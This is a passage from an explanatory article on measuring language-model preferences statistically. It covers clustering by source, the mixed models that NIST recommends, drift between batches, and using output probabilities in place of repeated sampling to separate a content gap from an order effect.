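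The problem also occurs in ordinary benchmarks when many questions come from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about using earlier results to plan how many sources and how many problems an evaluation needs. Rozado's 70 professions and the 13 models that wrote his CVs are sources in this sense. Two carpenters' CVs written by the same model are likely to have more in common than two CVs picked at random.

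Statistical models can keep these layers separate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends generalized linear mixed models for benchmarks. A mixed model gives each question its own difficulty and estimates how much difficulty varies between questions. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency was responding to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.

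For choices between two options, a mixed model could include a separate content gap and order effect for each pair and a separate shift for each wording. It would estimate how much the content gaps vary between pairs without labeling each pair a tie or a preference. If the gaps were all close to zero, that would be good evidence for tie-breaking across the whole set. But twelve pairs are too few to estimate this variation well.

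#### Changes between batches

Repeats may also not be independent if the model's behaviour shifts during an experiment, for example because the provider updates it. Suppose a researcher runs all the trials with Aqua Mist first in the morning and all those with Soft Sky Blue first in the afternoon. If the model's tendency to choose the first colour weakens at midday, the rate of choosing the first colour will differ between the two orders, just as it would if the model preferred Aqua Mist. Alternating the orders throughout the experiment prevents this.

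### Reading the probabilities directly

Many of these trials are unnecessary if researchers can read the model's probabilities, as Fitch did with Gemma 4. They can then calculate the content gap and the order effect without sampling error from two readings, one for each order of the options.

This works when the model answers immediately and the start of the answer identifies the option. A single letter is the simplest case. For longer answers, such as colour names, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of the successive pieces of text, unless the first piece already distinguishes the two options. The model should also give little probability to anything other than the two options, such as a refusal.

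The readings themselves can vary. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times and recorded the probability of choosing the first business plan, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The range was just as wide at temperature 0, and they attribute this remaining variation to hardware and rounding errors. In log-odds, the range is 0.75 to 2.44. That difference of 1.7 is more than three times the content gap in the worked example, so taking one reading in each order could easily point to the wrong option.

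Repeating the reading a few times largely solves this. If GPT-4o's readings follow a bell curve, their range of 1.7 across 100 readings implies a standard deviation of about 0.34. Ten readings in each order would then measure the content gap to within about 0.15. Counting choices would take about 700 trials to reach the same precision if there were no order effect, and about 9,700 with an order effect of 4.

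Like repeated trials, output probabilities apply only to the wording tested, however precise they are. They also can't replace sampling for models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model names a colour, its reasoning has usually settled the choice, so the probability is close to 0% or 100%. Another run might produce different reasoning and the opposite answer, and only repeated runs can show how often that happens.
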